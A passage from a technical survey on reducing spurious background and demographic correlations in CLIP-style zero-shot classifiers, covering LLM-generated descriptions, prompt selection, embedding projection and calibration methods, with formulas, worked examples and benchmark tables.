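However long the list of descriptions is, CLIP in effect compares the image with one averaged vector per class. Every sentence contains the class name, so averaging preserves the name's contribution while partly cancelling the effects of the added words. This gives a steadier estimate of how CLIP represents the name. But if the name's representation includes an association with water in every sentence, the average will include it too.

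Features from the wrong class lowered accuracy to 55.0%, below the score for the class name alone, so CLIP must respond to the description's content. Correct features may add little to what the name already conveys.

A broader description was more useful than a detailed one. Roth and colleagues used GPT-3 to find a category that covers all the classes in a dataset, then added it to the prompt, as in "a photo of a food: a ..." for a dataset of dishes. This alone raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 59.0%, although it applied to only five of the eight datasets. The category can clarify which sense of a word is meant, such as whether "boxer" means a dog or an athlete. Without a category, GPT-3 described a wasp when given the ImageNet class "Vespa", which is a scooter. But the category's meaning may not account for the whole gain, because on a dataset of bird species the prefix "land use" gave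 slightly higher accuracy than "bird".

### Do the descriptions work without the class name?

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, replied to Roth and colleagues with a test that separates the effect of a description's content from the effect of averaging prompts that repeat the class name. They used the class name in only one prompt per class and left it out of the descriptions. Apple pie, for example, gets "an image of apple pie" and "crispy brown crust". Random text should not help in this test, because there are no repeated class names to average.

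One method for selecting descriptions starts with the three classes CLIP rates most likely for an image. It then uses a few labelled pictures of each class to find descriptions that match one class much better than the other two. For example, "sailing through the air" helps tell an albatross from a penguin, but "is a seabird" doesn't because both are seabirds.

| Prompts | ImageNet | Bird species | Flowers |
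|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 61.9% | 51.7% | 62.8% |
| Name once, GPT-3's features | 62.0% | 51.8% | 63.0% |
| Name once, five selected features | 62.6% | 53.8% | 66.4% |
| No name, language model's features | 11.7% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| No name, selected features | 50.1% | 41.5% | 51.5% |

GPT-3's own lists gave almost no gain when the class name appeared only once, which supports Roth and colleagues. The selected features did better and worked fairly well even without the name. Ma and colleagues conclude that the content of descriptions helps if the features are selected well. The evidence varies by dataset. On flowers, selecting from a random pool gave 66.1%, almost as much as selecting from GPT-3's features.

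The selection also brings back the original ambiguity, because it depends on labelled images. If every labelled waterbird is on water, "surrounded by water" distinguishes the class as well as "webbed feet" does, so the images provide no basis for choosing "webbed feet" instead.

Later papers also suggest that selection matters. *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) attributes its gains to choosing the most informative descriptions. Newer language models have had mixed effects. In *microCLIP* (2025), descriptions from GPT-4o gave higher average accuracy than those from GPT-3, with a gain of 3.1 points for zero-shot classification of flowers. But in *[CLS] and [EOS] Tokens are not Enough for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), descriptions from GPT-5.4 performed about as well overall as the fixed template "a photo of a", though they did better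 on several of the nine datasets. CLIP's ability to use a description may therefore limit accuracy more than how well the language model writes it.

*MADS* (2025) argues that description methods rely heavily on what the vision-language model has already learned about the class names. Descriptions can still help when the model has learned nothing about a name. CLIP was trained before the word game Wordle became popular, and a search by name put none of Menon and Vondrick's Wordle images in its top ten results. A search with GPT-3's description found all of them, although there were only a few.

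### Spurious features in the descriptions

A language model may also describe an object's surroundings. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Black Sheep in the Herd*, asked one what a mountain bike looks like, and the answer included trees and a road as well as wheels. If a user adds the trees and road to the prompt, the description reinforces the correlation between the bike and its background, which it was supposed to remove.

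To find out how common such features are, Tian and colleagues checked the feature lists used by two existing methods: ArGue, which gets its features from a language model, and CPL, which picks them from a fixed vocabulary. For each class, they looked at five training images with heat maps of the regions that influenced the model, and consulted Wikipedia and ChatGPT. They counted a feature as spurious if it belonged to a separate object in the background, and about 6% of the features did. The researchers made all the judgements themselves, so others might classify some features differently.

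They then tried to prevent the problem by rewording the question they asked the language model. They used three instructions: "only focus on" the object, describe nothing else, and imagine being an expert on it. Each went either before or after the original question. The table gives accuracy on classes left out of training, averaged over four datasets. Both methods train on 16 images per class.

| Version of ArGue | Spurious features | Accuracy on new classes |
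|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.06% | 66.1% |
| With added instructions | 5.76% | 66.3% |
| Spurious features removed by hand | None | 67.7% |

Averaged over all six versions, the instructions removed only about one spurious feature in twenty, though the best wording may have done better. But no wording can give a language model information about what is in a particular set of photographs. Tian and colleagues point out that two datasets may have different spurious features because vehicles appear on a highway in one and in a parking lot in the other.

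Their remedy therefore uses images. In the first step, Spurious Attribute Probing, GPT-4V lists what is visible in the training images and judges whether each item is part of the object. A linear classifier trained on the features then shows how much each one influences the prediction. A feature counts as spurious if it is not part of the object but has more weight than the least important feature that is part of it. Removing these features raised average accuracy on new classes by 0.7 to 1.5 points for three methods on 11 datasets.

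The second step, Spurious Attribute Shielding, changes how the classifier is trained. If streetlights are spurious for "vehicle", an image generator produces pictures of streetlights, and the classifier is trained to tell them from vehicles. With this step added, the gain over the original three methods was 1.5 to 2.8 points. The step depends on GPT-4V's judgement of what is part of the object, which would be the wrong test for a user who wanted to classify terrain.

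Tian and colleagues also removed the spurious features from Menon and Vondrick's zero-shot method. Average accuracy on seven datasets fell from 66.6% to 65.8%, compared with 65.4% for CLIP without descriptions, so about two-thirds of the gain from descriptions had come from features that were not part of the object. This makes sense for ordinary photographs, where trees are evidence of a mountain bike.

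On test images without the spurious features, however, removing those features from ArGue's lists raised accuracy on new classes from 44.7% to 52.4%. Adila and colleagues also ask a language model for features, but use the answers to edit the image embeddings.

### Inferring the setting first

The setting can also be useful if the prompts name it openly. PerceptionCLIP, which An, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *PerceptionCLIP*, first estimates the setting of a photograph and then classifies the object given that setting. Let $s(y,z)$ be the similarity between image $x$ and a prompt that names class $y$ and setting $z$, such as "a photo of a landbird, on water". The first step estimates the probability of each setting:

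$$\hat p(z \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{y} e^{s(y,z)/\tau}}{\sum_{z'}\sum_{y} e^{s(y,z')/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how far the method trusts CLIP's estimate, and values above 1 spread the probability more evenly. The second step compares the classes within each setting and weights the results by the probability of the setting:

$$p(y \mid x,z) = \frac{e^{s(y,z)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s(y',z)}}, \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{z} p(y \mid x,z)\,\hat p(z \mid x).$$

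In the earlier two-axis example, the image of a waterbird on land has a similarity of 1.00 to the "on land" prompt for a waterbird and 0.28 to the one for a landbird. Its similarities to the corresponding "on water" prompts are −0.28 and −1.00. With $\tau = 1$, the probability of land is 0.78, and the probability of a waterbird is 0.67 given either setting. The bird is classified correctly even if the estimate of the setting is wrong, because both prompts in each comparison name the same background, so its effect cancels.

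There is some evidence of this effect in real embeddings, though they need not combine so neatly. An and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs in 13 ways, such as turning them upside down or blurring them, and added a description of the change to the prompt. A correct description raised accuracy by 1.2 points on average. A wrong description and a random string each raised it by 0.6 points, which suggests that about half the gain did not depend on the description being true. CLIP correctly classified images as altered or unaltered about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

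On unaltered ImageNet photographs, ViT-B/16 scored 66.7% with one template, 68.3% with the 80 hand-written ones and 68.8% with PerceptionCLIP using three kinds of context. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds changed much more, but not always for the better:

| Model | No setting | On land or on water | More detailed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.3% | 66.1% | 60.3% |
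| ViT-B/16 | 26.8% | 16.1% | 41.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.6% | 44.9% | 61.1% |

Naming only land and water helped one model substantially and harmed another. Adding backgrounds such as "in forest" improved on the original prompts in all four models, though average accuracy for ViT-B/32 fell from 87.3% to 78.6%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to wording.

Some of these figures also come from very few images. An and colleagues probably tested on the Waterbirds training set, because the exact percentages match whole numbers of images in that set's groups. If so, the number of waterbirds on land that ViT-B/16 classified correctly fell from 15 of 56 to 9.

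On CelebA, naming gender in the prompts raised worst-group accuracy by 0.9 to 6.6 points for three models and lowered it by 3.1 points for ViT-L/14. In both benchmarks, the researchers already knew which attribute was spurious and named it. A user who did not suspect that the background mattered would have no reason to mention it.

### Choosing the template that separates the classes

SAGE, the prompt-selection method of Ye and colleagues, requires no such knowledge. (Luo and colleagues use the same name for a different method.) It starts with 80 general templates, such as "a sketch of a ..." and "a blurry photo of a ...". For each image and each template $T$, it fills in every class name $c$ and computes a separation score, the difference between the highest and lowest similarity:

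$$\sigma_T(x) = \max_{c}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_I(x),\phi_T(T(c))\big) - \min_{c}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_I(x),\phi_T(T(c))\big).$$

It then classifies the image using the template with the highest score. An optional version averages the results from several high-scoring templates.

The table compares SAGE with two simpler ways of using the same templates on Waterbirds.

| Model | Worst group, one random template | Worst group, all 80 averaged | Worst group, SAGE |
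|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 45.8% | 48.4% | 41.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 34.2% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 39.6% | 33.3% | 47.8% |
| ALIGN | 46.6% | 46.1% | 47.0% |
| AltCLIP | 34.1% | 29.6% | 42.6% |
| Average | 40.1% | 36.2% | 44.9% |

SAGE was better than a random template for four of the five models but worse for ResNet-50. Every worst-group score was still worse than guessing. On CelebA, SAGE averaged 80.6%, compared with 74.9% for random templates.

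The results for averaging all 80 templates are also relevant to WaffleCLIP. Compared with using a random template, averaging raised overall accuracy on Waterbirds from 87.8% to 89.7% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 40.1% to 36.2%. Averaging gives a steadier estimate of the class name, but it apparently did not reduce the influence of the background on that estimate.

Wide separation is not in itself evidence that a template picks out the right concept. With two classes, the separation score is just the size of the difference between the two similarities, so SAGE chooses the template that gives the most decisive answer. Consider the waterbird on land at (0.6, −0.8) again, with three possible templates:

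| What the prompts represent | Similarity to "waterbird" | Similarity to "landbird" | Separation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only | 0.60 | −0.60 | 1.20 | waterbird |
| Bird and background | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 | landbird |
| Background only | −0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | landbird |

SAGE chooses correctly if only the first two templates are available. The second has a narrow separation because the bird and the background have opposing effects. But the third template has the widest separation of all, and the bird has no effect on it.

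Ye and colleagues argue that a biased prompt brings the probabilities of the two classes close together. This fits the second template but not the third. It also fits poorly with their own theorem about biased models, because the proof assumes the probability of the correct class is close to zero. The wrong class would then have a much higher probability than the correct one.

Ye and colleagues' direct evidence comes from CelebA, where templates with higher separation scores tended to have higher worst-group accuracy in all five models. They do not report this analysis for Waterbirds, where the background is a much stronger influence. With ViT-B/32, SAGE most often chose "a bright photo of a ..." for Waterbirds, followed by "a photo of a dirty ...". They suggest that a neutral word like "bright" may help the model focus on the object, and that an unusual one like "dirty" may move the text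 embedding away from familiar associations. They did not test either explanation, and neither phrase indicates whether the user means the bird or the background.

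## Can a feature be removed from a classifier by describing it?

Prompts normally describe what the user means, but they can also describe what to ignore. If the backgrounds in a set of bird photographs are misleading, a user can describe them with phrases such as "a water background", whose embeddings should point towards pictures of water. Several methods use these embeddings to find the direction that represents the background, then reduce its influence on the classifier without changing the model's weights.

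### Projecting out the background

The simplest method comes from research on word embeddings, where it served to remove associations between occupations and gender. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, applied it to CLIP's class prompts. Let $a$ be the embedding of a description of the background, scaled to length one, and let $t$ be the embedding of a class prompt. The part of $t$ that lies along $a$ is $(a \cdot t)\,a$. Subtracting it gives

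$$t' = t - (a \cdot t)\,a.$$

The dot product of $t'$ with $a$ is $a \cdot t - a \cdot t = 0$, so the new prompt embedding is at right angles to the description. This operation is an orthogonal projection. With several descriptions, whose embeddings form the columns of a matrix $A$, it becomes

$$t' = P_0\,t, \qquad P_0 = I - A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}.$$

The inverse prevents the part that overlapping descriptions share from being subtracted more than once. For Waterbirds, Chuang and colleagues used eight descriptions, including "This is a picture of a forest" and "This is a picture of an ocean".

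In the two-axis example, a perfect description of the background has the embedding (0, 1). Projection turns the waterbird prompt from (0.6, 0.8) into (0.6, 0) and the landbird prompt from (−0.6, −0.8) into (−0.6, 0). The waterbird on land at (0.6, −0.8) then gets these scores:

$$\text{waterbird: } (0.6)(0.6) + (-0.8)(0) = +0.36$$

$$\text{landbird: } (0.6)(-0.6) + (-0.8)(0) = -0.36$$

The classifier now correctly outputs "waterbird". The image embedding still contains the background, but the background no longer affects the scores. Projecting the image instead of the prompts would give the same scores, because $P_0$ is symmetric and so $(P_0 x) \cdot t = x \cdot (P_0 t)$. The choice of which side to edit matters only if the method also rescales the prompts or does something other than a full projection.

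Real prompts are more similar to the expected background than to the other one. Chuang and colleagues report that the waterbird prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.70 with water and 0.65 with land, while the landbird prompt had 0.66 with water and 0.75 with land. All four figures are high, presumably because any two short descriptions of pictures have much in common, but only the differences between the two class prompts affect the output.

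### When the description overlaps with the class

Projection works as intended only if the description's embedding points along the background and nothing else. But CLIP may have learned the word "water" partly from photographs of ducks and gulls, and "waterbird" contains the word "water". If the embedding of "water" is (0.6, 0.8), the same as the waterbird prompt, projection subtracts the whole prompt and leaves (0, 0). The landbird prompt lies on the same line in the opposite direction, so it also becomes (0, 0). Every image then scores 0 for both classes, and the classifier can't tell them apart.

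The table gives the score for the waterbird prompt after projection in some less extreme cases. The landbird score is always the same number with the opposite sign, so a positive figure means a correct answer.

| Embedding of "water" | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | −0.28 | 0.08 |

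When the description contains a little information about the bird, the margin narrows but the classifier makes no errors. In the last row, the description is more about the bird than the background, and the classifier follows the background again.

CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so removing a few directions is unlikely to erase a class completely. Still, projection alone was not very effective in Chuang and colleagues' tests. With a ResNet-50 model, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 39.6% to 48.1%. On CelebA, they report that accuracy for the worst group fell from 75.9% to 61.4%, but the same figures appear in their Waterbirds results for another model, so one set may be a copying error.

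### Calibration with pairs of prompts

To find the direction more reliably, Chuang and colleagues added a calibration step. It uses pairs of prompts that name the same class with different backgrounds, such as "This is a picture of a waterbird with water background" and the same sentence with "land background". If the projection removes the background properly, the two prompts should end up with the same embedding. Suppose there are $n$ such pairs, and let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two embeddings in pair $i$. The calibrated matrix stays close to $P_0$ while bringing the pairs together:

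$$\min_{P}\ \lVert P - P_0 \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert P\,\delta_i\rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives an exact solution, so no training is necessary:

$$P^{*} = P_0\,C^{-1}, \qquad C = I + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,\delta_i^{\top}.$$

The inverse shrinks the directions in which the members of a pair differ. In the two-axis example, the difference between (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) is (0, 1.6). Its bird coordinate is 0 because both prompts name the same bird. With $\lambda = 1000$, the value used in the experiments, calibration divides the background coordinate by $1 + 1000 \times 1.6^2 = 2561$ and leaves the bird coordinate unchanged.

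A bad initial projection can still cause errors because $P_0$ remains in the formula. If "water" is at (0.6, 0.8), the combined method gives the waterbird on land a score of 0.46, which is correct, but the waterbird on water still scores 0 because it lies along the deleted direction. Calibration without projection would solve this invented case, but Chuang and colleagues found that leaving out the projection lowered performance on the real Waterbirds images. On CelebA, calibration alone did well, which they attribute to gender being easier to describe than a background.

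Together, the two steps raised the worst-group accuracy of ResNet-50 to 74.0% on Waterbirds and 82.2% on CelebA. The most informative ablation removed the class names from the pairs, so that each prompt described only the spurious attribute, and accuracy fell to 57.5% on Waterbirds and 52.8% on CelebA. The direction from land to water apparently depends on what else the prompt mentions, so a user has to describe the intended class and the unwanted feature together.

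Chuang and colleagues also applied calibration to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that takes text embeddings from CLIP. Given the prompt "a photo of a waterbird", the original model put the bird in water in all their sample images. After calibration, it drew some of the birds on land. The pairs for this experiment named a hundred animals that GPT-4 had listed.

### Features proposed by a language model

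Chuang and colleagues wrote their own list of spurious features. RoboShot, the method of Adila and colleagues, gets the list from a language model. They put questions to ChatGPT such as "What are the biased/spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds?" and got back pairs of phrases like "water background" and "land background". A similar question about true characteristics produced "short beak" and "long beak". For each pair $s^1, s^2$, the difference between the embeddings gives a direction:

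$$v = \frac{\phi_T(s^1) - \phi_T(s^2)}{\lVert \phi_T(s^1) - \phi_T(s^2)\rVert}.$$

RoboShot then edits the image embedding $x$. It removes each harmful direction $v$ and amplifies each helpful direction $u$:

$$x \leftarrow x - (x \cdot v)\,v, \qquad x \leftarrow x + (x \cdot u)\,u.$$

RoboShot removes a direction by orthogonal projection, then rescales the embedding to length one. It amplifies a direction $u$ by doubling the embedding's component along $u$. If there are several directions of one type, it first replaces them with an equivalent set of perpendicular directions.

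The directions do not have to be exact. In an example from Adila and colleagues, a landbird over water has an embedding of 0.7 water and 0.3 landbird. They suppose that the harmful direction is 0.9 water and 0.1 landbird. Removing it leaves −0.02 water and 0.22 landbird, which is enough to correct the output. Amplifying a helpful direction of 0.1 water and 0.9 landbird then raises the landbird component to 0.43.

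They also prove a bound on how much of a harmful feature remains. The proof assumes that the embedding of each description has a fixed weight $\gamma$ on the feature it names, and random weights with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ on all the others. If there are $k$ features in total and $m$ descriptions, all with the same $\gamma$, the expected remainder is at most

$$\frac{(k-1)\,\sigma^2 + (m-1)\,\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}$$

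times the original amount. With 20 features, four descriptions, $\gamma = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, that is 22%. The bound does not cover the failure case above, because an association between "water" and "waterbird" is systematic and does not average out to zero.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for an ablation that separates the two steps. VLCS contains photographs of the same kinds of object from four datasets, and BiomedCLIP is a version of CLIP for medical images.

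| Dataset and model | Unedited | Removal only | Amplification only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 27.9% | 50.4% | 30.2% | 54.4% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 27.3% | 35.8% | 29.8% | 45.2% |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 72.7% | 81.5% | 71.3% | 80.5% |
| VLCS, ViT-B/32 | 20.5% | 22.7% | 29.5% | 33.0% |
| Chest X-rays, BiomedCLIP | 28.9% | 41.8% | 21.8% | 41.6% |

On most of these datasets, describing what to ignore helped more than describing what to look for. Amplification alone made the X-ray results worse. VLCS is the exception, and its photographs differ in many ways that a short list of spurious features would probably miss.

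The results depended a lot on which language model wrote the descriptions. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy rose from 27.9% without editing to 54.4% with ChatGPT's descriptions, 39.9% with GPT-2's, 36.5% with LLaMA's and 32.4% with Flan-T5's. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, GPT-2's descriptions lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 74.0%, and LLaMA's lowered it to 71.9%. These language models are old, and a current one would probably propose better features. But the task description would still give it no information about how a particular vision-language model embeds the words. Even with ChatGPT's descriptions, RoboShot lowered ALIGN's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 50.3% to 41.0% and its average accuracy from 72.0% to 50.9%.

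### Shifting images according to their background

Projection subtracts a different amount from each image, depending on how far the image lies along the description. TIE, the method Lu, Chai and Wang (2025) present in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, instead subtracts the same vector from every image that has the same background.

They derive it from a simplified model in which an image embedding $h$ has a background coordinate with mean $a$ (+1 for water, −1 for land), a bird coordinate with mean $y$ (+1 for waterbirds, −1 for landbirds), and normally distributed noise. The class prompts fix a linear classifier $w$, which outputs "waterbird" when $w \cdot h > 0$. For one background, let $m_+$ and $m_-$ be the mean scores of waterbirds and landbirds, and let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the scores. Adding a vector $v_a$ to all these images raises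 every score by $s = w \cdot v_a$ and leaves the spread unchanged. The accuracies of the two groups then add up to

$$\Phi\Big(\frac{m_+ + s}{\tau}\Big) + 1 - \Phi\Big(\frac{m_- + s}{\tau}\Big).$$

The derivative is zero when the normal curve has the same height at both points. Since $m_+$ and $m_-$ differ, the points must be on opposite sides of zero at equal distances, so

$$s = -\tfrac{1}{2}(m_+ + m_-).$$

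The best shift therefore puts the decision boundary halfway between the two kinds of bird. In this model, the vector $(-a, 0, \dots, 0)$ does this by cancelling the average background.

In practice, a prompt such as "a photo with a water background" supplies the direction. If $b_a$ is its embedding, scaled to length one, TIE computes

$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda_a b_a, \qquad \lambda_a = \mathbb{E}[\,h \cdot b_a\,],$$

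where the average covers the images with background $a$. In the two-axis example, "land" has the embedding (0, −1) and the average is 0.8. The waterbird on land moves from (0.6, −0.8) to (0.6, 0) and scores 0.36, just as it does after projection.

Projection and TIE differ when the description is wrong. Suppose again that "water" is at (0.6, 0.8) and "land" at (−0.6, −0.8), where projection erased both classes. If waterbirds and landbirds are equally common on each background, TIE gives all four kinds of image a score of 0.36 for the correct class. TIE shifts all images with the same background by the same amount, which preserves the differences between them and moves only the threshold between the classes. It is therefore equivalent to using a separate threshold for each background.

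If the description is imprecise, the position of that threshold depends on how common each class is. In the Waterbirds training set, 98% of the birds on land are landbirds. If $\lambda_a$ in the invented case were estimated from those images, landbirds on land would score about 0.01, almost on the boundary. Lu and colleagues tested for this problem on Waterbirds and found no significant difference in average projection between the two kinds of bird. A non-significant result is only weak evidence that the averages are equal, but their estimate of $\lambda_a$ was also close to the best of the values they tried.

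TIE's main requirement is a background label for every image it classifies. The benchmark supplies these labels, but a user would seldom have them. Lu and colleagues therefore offer a variant, TIE*, in which CLIP predicts the background by zero-shot classification, using the background prompts in place of the class prompts.

A wrong guess about the background can be worse than no correction. If CLIP mistakes the land behind the waterbird for water, TIE* moves the image embedding from (0.6, −0.8) to (0.6, −1.6), and its score for the waterbird prompt drops from −0.28 to −0.92. On the real benchmark with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 78.8% with the true backgrounds and 61.6% with guessed ones. With ResNet-50, it was 53.0% with the true backgrounds and 34.1% with guessed ones, slightly below the 35.4% for ordinary class prompts.

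Changing the wording of the background prompts also affected TIE* more than TIE. Lu and colleagues compared the bare name of the background with a longer prompt beginning "A photo with a spurious feature". With ViT-B/32, the longer prompt lowered TIE's score from 71.0% to 69.6% but raised TIE*'s from 56.1% to 67.6%. The wording seems to matter mostly for TIE*'s guess about the background. When they replaced that guess with a small classifier trained on 1,000 images with labelled backgrounds, the result nearly matched TIE.

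### Rescaling scores with reference images

TIE moves an image's embedding according to the image's background, whereas density-aware translation leaves the embedding unchanged and adjusts the image's scores. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues start from the observation that common kinds of picture lie near the centre of CLIP's image embeddings and rare kinds lie further out. Cosine similarity doesn't account for how a group's images are spread, so an image can be quite similar to the group's prompt yet look unlike its actual images.

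The method needs a small reference set for every group, such as waterbirds on land. For Waterbirds each set has 56 images, the size of the smallest group in the training data. Let $z$ be the embedding of a new image, $N_k(z)$ its $k$ nearest neighbours in the reference set for class $y$ and background $a$, and $d_k$ the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour there. The method computes

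$$D_{y,a}(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(z)} \frac{d_k(z)}{d_k(o)}.$$

This ratio is about 1 when the image is as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs, and larger when the image lies outside the group. The similarity $s_{y,a}$ between the image and the group prompt then becomes

$$\tilde s_{y,a} = \frac{s_{y,a}}{(D_{y,a}(z) + \varepsilon)^{\lambda}},$$

with a tiny $\varepsilon$ to avoid division by zero. The output is usually the class of the group with the highest rescaled score. For each class, the method also averages the rescaled scores over the backgrounds, together with the similarity to the plain class prompt, and this average decides the output if it is higher than all the group scores.

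On Waterbirds, $\lambda$ is 10, which makes the rescaling strong. Suppose a waterbird on land has a similarity of 0.25 to the prompt for landbirds on land and 0.24 to the prompt for its own group, and the corresponding ratios are 1.10 and 1.02. The rescaled scores are 0.096 and 0.197, so the output changes from "landbird" to "waterbird". An 8% difference in the ratios outweighs a 4% difference in the similarities, so the reference images may contribute more to the decision than the words do.

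The theoretical argument assumes that $\log D$ is a negative multiple of the group's log density, plus a constant and a bounded error. Dividing by $D^{\lambda}$ then adds a multiple of the log density to the log score. This ranks the groups as an ideal statistical classifier would whenever the differences in density are large enough to outweigh the other terms.

A variant called DAT* estimates the backgrounds of the reference images in the same way as TIE* but still uses their true class labels. If every waterbird in the training data is on water, no reference images exist for waterbirds on land. The published algorithm sets $D$ to infinity when a reference set is too small, which gives the missing group a score of zero. The method is therefore poorly suited to data in which class and background are completely correlated.

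In an ablation with ViT-L/14, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues varied the background descriptions that DAT* uses to sort its reference images. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% with the general terms "fluid" and "ground", 79.8% with "water" and "land", and 80.1% with an average over specific terms such as "lake water" and "farmland". With the same model, however, deliberately assigning 15% of the reference images to the wrong group barely changed the full method's accuracy, which was 83.7% compared with 83.3% without the added errors.

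### Removing only part of the feature

Full projection also discards any useful information along the removed direction. In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (March 2026), Lian, Hu and colleagues derive a formula for how much to keep. They studied human attributes such as gender, age and skin tone, and did not test the formula on backgrounds.

For each value of the attribute, GPT-5 writes several versions of the prompt, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a man doctor". The method averages the embeddings for each value, then subtracts one value's average from another's. As in calibration, the subtraction is assumed to cancel the class and leave only the attribute.

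Any embedding $e$ of length one has a part $e_{\parallel}$ along the attribute directions and a part $e_{\perp}$ at right angles to them, with lengths $p$ and $q$. The edited embedding is

$$u = r\,\frac{e_{\parallel}}{p} + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{e_{\perp}}{q}.$$

With $r = 0$ this is a full projection, rescaled to length one, and with $r = p$ nothing changes. In between, a smaller $r$ leaves less of the attribute but moves the embedding further from the original. Lian and colleagues measure the movement by $1 - u \cdot e$. Their solution makes the remaining attribute, as a share of its maximum $p$, equal to the movement as a share of its maximum $1 - q$:

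$$r^{*} = \frac{E - q\sqrt{E^2 - p^2}}{E^2 + q^2}, \qquad E = p + \frac{1-q}{p}.$$

For the waterbird prompt at (0.6, 0.8), $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.6, which gives $r^{*} = 0.33$. The prompt becomes (0.94, 0.33) and keeps about 42% of its background component. The same formula moves the waterbird on land to (0.94, −0.33). Their similarity rises from −0.28 to 0.78, and the output is correct.

The guarantee limits how much the similarity between an image and a prompt can change. If the formula moves the image embedding by $\ell_I$ and the prompt embedding by $\ell_T$, the similarity changes by at most $\sqrt{2\ell_I} + \sqrt{2\ell_T}$. In the example, the limit is 1.16 and the actual change is 1.06. The limit is lower when the attribute makes up less of the embedding. Limiting the change does not guarantee accuracy, as Lian and colleagues acknowledge, and in this example the large change is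 what corrects the answer.

They tested the method on hair colour in CelebA with four groups defined by gender and age. They measured unfairness as the average difference in accuracy between pairs of groups, for whichever hair colour had the larger difference. With ViT-L/14, this difference fell from 45.0 to 40.1 points, so most of the disparity remained. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 54.0% to 56.5%.

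In the ablation, editing only the prompts left a disparity of 41.1 points, and editing only the images left 41.7. Editing one side would be enough with a full projection, but here part of the attribute remains on each side after editing, so editing both reduces the product of the two parts further.

### Finding the directions in images

Text descriptions can also help choose among directions that come from images. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) decomposed a collection of image embeddings into 50 directions. They then rotated the directions so that each image would have a large value on only a few of them, which tends to make the directions easier to interpret. They compared the directions with text descriptions to find the ones that represented backgrounds, and rebuilt the image embeddings without those.

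On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, removing the background directions raised worst-group accuracy from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 directions gave only 39.0%, so the decomposition itself contributed little. On CelebA, accuracy rose only from 74.2% to 75.1%.

An imprecise description does less harm here, since it only has to match the right direction more closely than it matches the others. But the mathematical guarantee holds only if the features vary independently across the images. If every waterbird in the collection is on water, the bird and the background may not separate into different directions, in which case no description could remove one without the other.

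### Baseline descriptions in rewards for agents

Rocamonde and colleagues (2023) used a similar method to train agents with rewards from CLIP in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded a simulated humanoid robot according to how well an image of it matched a sentence describing the goal, such as kneeling. They could also add a neutral baseline description, such as "a humanoid robot", and draw a line in embedding space from the baseline to the goal. The method then moves the image embedding part or all of the way to its projection on this line before comparing it with the goal, which weakens features that do not distinguish the two descriptions. Chuang and colleagues' projection deletes only the directions a user names, whereas a full projection onto this line deletes everything except one direction. The user does not have to list the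 irrelevant features, but anything associated with the goal sentence, such as a typical setting for kneeling, remains in the reward. Rocamonde and colleagues found that the baseline could improve performance. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), a vision-language model instead judged which of two images better matched the goal, and agents trained on these judgements generally did better than agents trained on CLIP similarity, though this comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

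## Can descriptions change what a classifier learns in training?

Projection and similar edits leave a model's weights unchanged. A user who plans to train a classifier on labelled images can instead use words during training to influence which features it learns. This matters most when the core and spurious attributes are completely correlated.

### Guiding attention with a phrase

CLIP's training captions may rarely include the word "landbird", but they must include "bird" a great many times. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) takes advantage of this in a method called GALS. CLIP only locates the bird, and a second network learns from the labels which kind of bird it is.

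The user first writes a phrase for the subject of the task, such as "a photo of a bird". A technique called GradCAM then estimates how much each region of the picture contributes to the similarity between the image and the phrase. With CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, the result is a 7 × 7 grid of values, which GALS enlarges to the size of the image and rescales to between 0 and 1. Let $A_i$ be this map for training image $x_i$, $y_i$ the image's label and $\hat y_i$ the output of the second network. For a batch of $m$ images, the loss is

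$$L = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i \cdot \log \hat y_i \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big\lVert \frac{\partial \hat y_i}{\partial x_i}\,(1 - A_i)\Big\rVert_1 .$$

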